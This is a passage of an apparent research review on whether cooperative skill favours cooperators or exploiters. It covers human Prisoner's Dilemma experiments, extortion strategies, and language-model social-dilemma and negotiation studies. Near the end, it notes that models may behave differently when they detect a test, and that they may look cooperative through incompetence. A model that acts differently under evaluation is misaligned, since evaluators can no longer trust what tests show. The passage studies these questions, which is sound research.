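A coalition of 50 does better by admitting everyone, but a coalition of 10 doesn't. If a coalition of *x* members admits all 100 − *x* outsiders, each member gives up takings of (100 − *x*)/*x* and gains 0.03 × (100 − *x*) from the newcomers. The break-even size is 1/0.03, or about 33 members.

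The reply is therefore strongest if it takes many people to hold power over the rest. Cooperative skill can also strengthen it. If members learn to gain 0.06 from each other instead of 0.03, the break-even size falls from 33 to 17, so smaller coalitions have a reason to admit everyone. But if the skill also doubles what they can take from each outsider, the break-even size stays at 33.

Even a group that includes every seller leaves out the buyers, who can't join it. Buyers could use cooperative skill to bargain together, but each has much less reason to organise than a seller does. In the market described above, about 100 potential buyers lose an average of 0.39 each when prices rise to the monopoly level, while each seller gains about 30 times as much. The buyers' combined loss is 39, so an AI program that bargained for all of them could help overcome their weaker individual incentives.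 Spreading cooperative skill widely can protect the people who would lose from collusion only if they can also use it together.

### What the major transitions leave out

Dafoe and colleagues' historical argument relies on past successes of broad cooperation, from the first complex cells to modern states. But the record may show so much success mainly because the winners survived. Suppose 1,000 groups try to form larger cooperative structures. Ten succeed and gain 50 each, while 990 fail and lose 1 each. The 1,000 groups lose 490 in total, but someone who sees only the survivors would conclude that the average attempt gained 50.

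We also can't tell how groups won just from the fact that they survived. A group whose members cooperate well can grow by producing more or by taking land from its neighbours. If large cooperative groups are equally likely to dominate either way, their dominance is no evidence of which happened.

Natural selection favours whatever increases a lineage's share of the population, so success, like rank, depends on how others do. Suppose a lineage makes up 10% of a population. If it doubles in number while all the others triple, its share falls to 6.9% even though it has grown. If its own numbers stay the same but it halves everyone else's, its share rises to 18%. Since a lineage can succeed just by harming its rivals, evolutionary success is weak evidence that anyone became better off.

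To support the claim about welfare, historians would need to compare how members and outsiders lived before and after a large cooperative structure formed, and to include failed attempts. This may be possible for some early states, since skeletons preserve signs of nutrition and disease, but there is no obvious equivalent for the first complex cells.

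## What experiments with people and AI agents show

Experimenters can give the same game to groups that differ in skill and compare what they earn, whereas nobody can repeat the rise of a state with less skilful citizens. Most such studies measure "yields more" in only one of its three senses, the group's total gain. A few also allow a comparison of gains per person or show who gained more than whom.

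### Sorting people by reasoning score

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied whether people who reason better also cooperate more. Students took an abstract reasoning test and, on another day, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The experimenters put higher scorers in some sessions and lower scorers in others, without telling anyone how they had formed the groups.

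Each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another. When a match ended, everyone got a new partner.

In the working-paper version, Proto and colleagues report that both groups began with similar cooperation rates. The rate then rose to 80–90% among higher scorers but stayed at about 40% among lower scorers. Part of the gap arose because lower scorers defected more often right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", the failure to apply a rule that one knows and can state.

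Better reasoning didn't make people cooperate unconditionally. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The groups also did about equally well in games where nobody gains by breaking an agreement, such as the Stag Hunt, in which joining the hunt is the best reply to a partner who joins it. So reasoning skill mattered most where players had to give up a small gain now to keep a larger one later.

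Proto and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used and what each strategy would earn against the mix in its group. This allows a comparison of roles. The table shows players who always defect and conditional cooperators, who start by cooperating and answer defection with defection. It covers matches late in the sessions, at a point where both groups had played equally often:

| | Higher scorers | Lower scorers | Difference |
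|---|---|---|---|
| Share who always defect | 21% | 43% | |
| Share who cooperate conditionally | 74% | 50% | |
| Earnings per round from always defecting | 30.75 | 29.99 | 0.76 |
| Earnings per round from conditional cooperation | 42.43 | 36.79 | 5.64 |

Conditional cooperators earn more per head than defectors in both groups and benefit far more from being in the skilled group. This is the most direct support for the positive-sum argument among the experiments in this section.

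The advantage comes mostly from having more cooperators to play with. With these payoffs, a conditional cooperator averages 48 per round against another conditional cooperator and 21.75 against a defector, while a defector averages 31.25 against a conditional cooperator and 25 against another defector. If 1% of the group switches from defecting to conditional cooperation, a conditional cooperator's average rises by about 0.26 and a defector's by about 0.06. In the first section's population of strangers, an extra cooperator helped defectors more than cooperators. Retaliation reverses this, as long as partners meet again often enough. At a continuation probability of 50%, defecting paid about 9% more than conditional cooperation among the lower scorers and about the same among the higher scorers.

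The game also gives exploiters little to gain. Defecting against a cooperator earns the defector only 2 more and lowers the partner's payoff by 36. By the formula for repeated games, a continuation probability of just 0.08 is enough to make cooperation possible. Better reasoning can therefore do little for an exploiter in this game, and the experiment doesn't show what the same skill would do where betrayal brings a large gain.

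### Who gains when skill levels are mixed

In the sorted sessions, everyone played against people of similar ability. The positive-sum argument is most in doubt when one party is more skilled than the other. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) came closer to testing that case. At the University of Heidelberg, 108 people played in sorted sessions and 106 in mixed ones, with the same payoffs and a 75% chance of another round.

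In the first 20 matches, lower scorers earned about 5.6 units more in mixed sessions than among themselves, and higher scorers earned about 2.5 units less. With equal numbers of each, average earnings rise by about 1.5 units. After the twentieth match, the higher scorers' loss was no longer statistically significant, but the lower scorers kept their gain.

Proto and colleagues attribute the pattern to mistakes. Players can lose track of their own plan or press the wrong button, and lower scorers did both more often. Over four rounds, the average length of a match, the chance that neither player slips is 85% if each slips in 2% of rounds, and 43% if each slips in 10%. In the researchers' model, harsher strategies spread as mistakes become more common. Consistent with this, when a partner defected while they cooperated, higher scorers were less likely to cooperate again in mixed sessions than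 in sessions among themselves.

The more skilled players lost a little at first, and the less skilled learned to cooperate faster. Proto and colleagues had seen something similar in the unsorted sessions of their earlier study, where higher scorers earned more but the two groups' earnings converged by the end. The researchers took this as a sign that the more intelligent players were not extracting surplus from the others. That is a reasonable reading, but there was little surplus to extract because a player could gain only 2 units from a betrayal.

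The result may also depend on people not knowing their partners' scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, reports that disclosing the scores reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In one version of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, higher scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred.

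### Extortion in repeated games

The players in these studies chose their own strategies, and few set out to exploit anyone. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how a player could deliberately exploit a partner in a long game. A player using an *extortion strategy* ensures that their own gain above the payoff for mutual defection is a fixed multiple of their partner's gain above it.

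One of their examples uses the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a multiple of 3. The extortioner looks only at the last round:

| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, partner) | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 |

To see why this works, count cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0, and look at the step from what the extortioner just did to its chance of cooperating next. After mutual cooperation, the step goes from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. In all four rows, the change equals

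[(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)] / 26

Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The expression in square brackets therefore averages zero too, so the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

The partner decides only how large the two gains are. Suppose it cooperates at a constant rate, regardless of what the extortioner does:

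| Partner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Two thirds of the time | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A partner who cares only about its own earnings does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner then takes three quarters of the gain. This counts against the positive-sum argument, because the exploiter gets most of the surplus the two create. But the guarantee covers only which of the two earns more, not whether extortion earns more than another strategy would.

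#### Extortioners in a population

Two extortioners who meet end up earning 1 each, because once both have defected, neither ever cooperates again. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2013) that extortion is not a stable outcome of natural selection in reasonably large populations, though it can help cooperation to evolve.

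With the example strategy, the first extortioner in a population of unconditional cooperators earns 3.73 while the others earn 3, so extortion spreads until 44% of the population are extortioners and both types earn about 2.5. Against tit-for-tat players, who copy their partner's last move, an extortioner earns only 1, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other. Extortioners also can't keep tit-for-tat players out. A tit-for-tat player among extortioners earns the same 1 as they do, so its type can survive by chance, and once there are several, they earn more by playing one another.

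In very small populations, however, extortioners can outscore a cooperator. If one unconditional cooperator lives among extortioners and everybody plays everybody else, the cooperator averages 1.91. Each extortioner gets 3.73 from the cooperator and 1 from every other extortioner, so with three players it averages 2.36, more than the cooperator. With four players, everyone averages 1.91, and with five or more the cooperator is ahead. Extortion therefore does best when there are few other extortioners.

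Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also found that extortion does particularly well when two separate populations deal with each other, and that it benefits the population that adapts more slowly. A party that doesn't adjust has in effect committed itself, so the other side gives in. A large firm with a fixed policy might have this advantage over customers who can change their behaviour quickly.

#### How people respond

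People don't always give in to extortion. In Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), participants faced either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents, but less than the generous co-players did. People punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, even though this also reduced their own earnings.

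Refusing to cooperate punishes an extortioner at fairly little loss to the partner. In the example above, a partner who cooperates two thirds of the time instead of every time loses 0.24 per round, while the extortioner loses 0.73 and is left with the 3 it could have had from mutual cooperation. Exploitation therefore "yields more" in this experiment only in the sense that extortioners earned more than their own partners, since generous players earned more on average than extortioners did.

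The threat of refusal works less well when victims can't tell that the other party is getting more, or when they need the deal too badly to turn it down. Software agents that only maximise their own score would also have no reason to punish an unfair partner when doing so lowers that score.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models can now play the same games, and researchers can repeat a match thousands of times. Early comparisons suggested that models with more reasoning ability cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado found that groups that included more reasoning models cooperated less and gained less in repeated interactions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also linked reasoning to less cooperation in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025).

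Both studies used public goods games. In a simple version, three players each have 1 unit and can keep it or put it in a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit, but the other two also get 0.5 each. Each player ends up with 1.5 if everybody contributes and 1 if nobody does.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this game and three other dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points. With nothing in place to support cooperation, all the modern models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game.

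Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of support for cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round but can see what those partners did before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, knowing its plan in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

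In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. A simple contract can require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve the same result by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it and defecting for a player who delegates alone.

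The table gives average earnings across the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more:

| Support | Average of all models | Highest-earning model | GPT-4o | Average after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
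| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

(With a more detailed form of reputation, which also covered what partners' earlier partners had done, the average fell to 0.23.)

The averages measure total gain, which contracts and mediation increase most. Competition between models removes most of the little cooperation that occurs without supporting mechanisms, but makes cooperation nearly universal under repetition, mediation or contracts.

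Comparing what each model earned comes closer to comparing cooperators with exploiters. With nothing to support cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated most and earned least, as cooperators did in the population of strangers. But it also earned least under repetition, mediation and contracts, where cooperating was a good choice. It often failed to delegate to the chosen mediator, and it sometimes identified the action that was better whatever the others did but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its low earnings may therefore be due more to mistakes like these than to its willingness to cooperate.

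Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest score, 1.14, which was more than it would have earned if every model had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56. A model can score above 1 by collecting payments under a contract or by defecting against a partner that cooperates, and the average doesn't separate the two. Either way, some of Gemini's score came from other models' losses. After the simulated switching, its score fell to 1.00 because the models it had been profiting from had become rare.

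Repetition worked about equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which makes sense because all three are above the threshold of 0.5 for those payoffs. With reputation, however, the models cooperated more when the chance of future rounds was lower. Calculation about the future can't explain that, so at least some of what looks like strategy in these games has another cause.

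### Value created and value claimed

Negotiation gives skilled agents more ways to exploit each other than a game with only two choices does. It also lets researchers record two results for every match. *Value created* is how much the deal is worth to the parties together, and *value claimed* is how much of that one party gets. These correspond to total gain and gain per head.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm agents, which tended to be friendly, express gratitude and ask questions, did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but dominance was associated with long conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

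If a deal is worth 100, a warm agent that gets half of it and closes 90% of its negotiations averages 45 for its user. A dominant agent that gets 60% of each deal has to close at least 75% of its negotiations to do as well. At that rate, its counterparts average 30, compared with 45 for the warm agent's counterparts. A tournament that ranked agents only by the value they claimed would rate the two equally and miss the difference for their counterparts.

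The association between warmth and better results is encouraging for the positive-sum argument, but warmth is a style and doesn't necessarily reflect a cooperative motive, since a fraudster can be warm too. The people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other respects, so the association doesn't show how much warmth itself contributed.

### What toy games can't show

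These results concern the tendency to defect, which is a propensity rather than a skill, so none of them shows whether a skill favours cooperators or exploiters. A stronger model that defects more in a one-shot game may be following its instructions to maximise points. The same model might be better than a weaker one at keeping an agreement that it has reason to keep. Tewolde and colleagues' models mostly cited self-interest to justify both defecting and cooperating.

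In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that experiments of this kind can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings, because the games are too simple and models respond strongly to how a researcher words them. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also probably in the models' training data, and models may behave differently when they detect a test. Tilli adds that language models are not very strategic, so they may cooperate out of incompetence, which could give false reassurance about their safety.

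GPT-4o's random choices fit that last worry well. Most of the newer models in the same study found and accepted workable contracts, so they are harder to dismiss as unstrategic, at least in small games. Tilli's other objections still apply to them. Tewolde and colleagues themselves suspect that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is common in training data.

The games are still useful despite these objections. A small game can refute a universal claim, such as the claim that better reasoners always cooperate more. It can also show that a mechanism can work. It can't show how often agents in real markets will meet partners again, sign contracts or find victims, and the balance between cooperators and exploiters depends on those frequencies.

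### The missing experiment

Tilli proposes studying properties of agents one at a time, including theory of mind, credibility, persuasiveness and the ability to coerce. For each, researchers would study how it affects the outcomes of interactions and how much of it agents have. To test the positive-sum argument, they would also have to measure a skill's effect separately for cooperators and exploiters.

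None of the experiments described so far does this. Proto and colleagues sorted people by skill but let them choose their own roles. Tewolde and colleagues compared whole models, which differ in many skills and tendencies. The pricing experiments varied agents' instructions, and the arming experiment varied how decisive a contest was.

A suitable experiment could start with copies of a single model. The researchers would tell some copies to seek deals that benefit both sides and others to gain as much as possible at their partner's expense. They would then vary one skill. For instance, they could vary understanding of others by giving half of the copies in each role an accurate description of what their partner wants. The game would have to offer real opportunities for both trade and deceit, and the researchers would need to check that the extra information hadn't changed what the agents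 were trying to do.

Invented results show how to read such an experiment:

| | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain from the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's earnings | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Cooperator's partner | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Exploiter's earnings | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Exploiter's victim | −5 | −9 | −4 |

Here the skill adds 4 to a cooperator's earnings and 3 to an exploiter's, although exploiters still earn more overall, 15 against 14. An experiment that measured only overall earnings would therefore give the wrong answer about which group gains more from the skill. Once victims' losses are counted, the skill adds 8 to the combined earnings of each cooperative pair and takes 1 from those of each exploitative pair, so it raises total welfare unless exploitative pairs are more than eight times as common.

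Other versions would test the argument where it seems most likely to fail. In one, both parties would get the skill, to see whether the exploiter gains less from it when the victim has it too. In another, each exploiter could approach several victims at once. With two victims and the figures above, the exploiter's gain from the skill would rise to 6, more than the cooperator's 4. Researchers could also raise the payoff for a single betrayal, or let agents refuse a partner with a bad record.

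The comparison needs many matches because it is a difference between two differences. If earnings per match have a standard deviation of 5, and researchers run 400 matches for each of the four combinations of role and skill, the standard error of the comparison is 0.5, so a true difference of 1 would be only just detectable. Recruiting people for 1,600 matches is expensive, but running that many between AI agents is not, and Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions. Finding a setting realistic enough to answer Tilli's objections is probably harder than paying for the matches.
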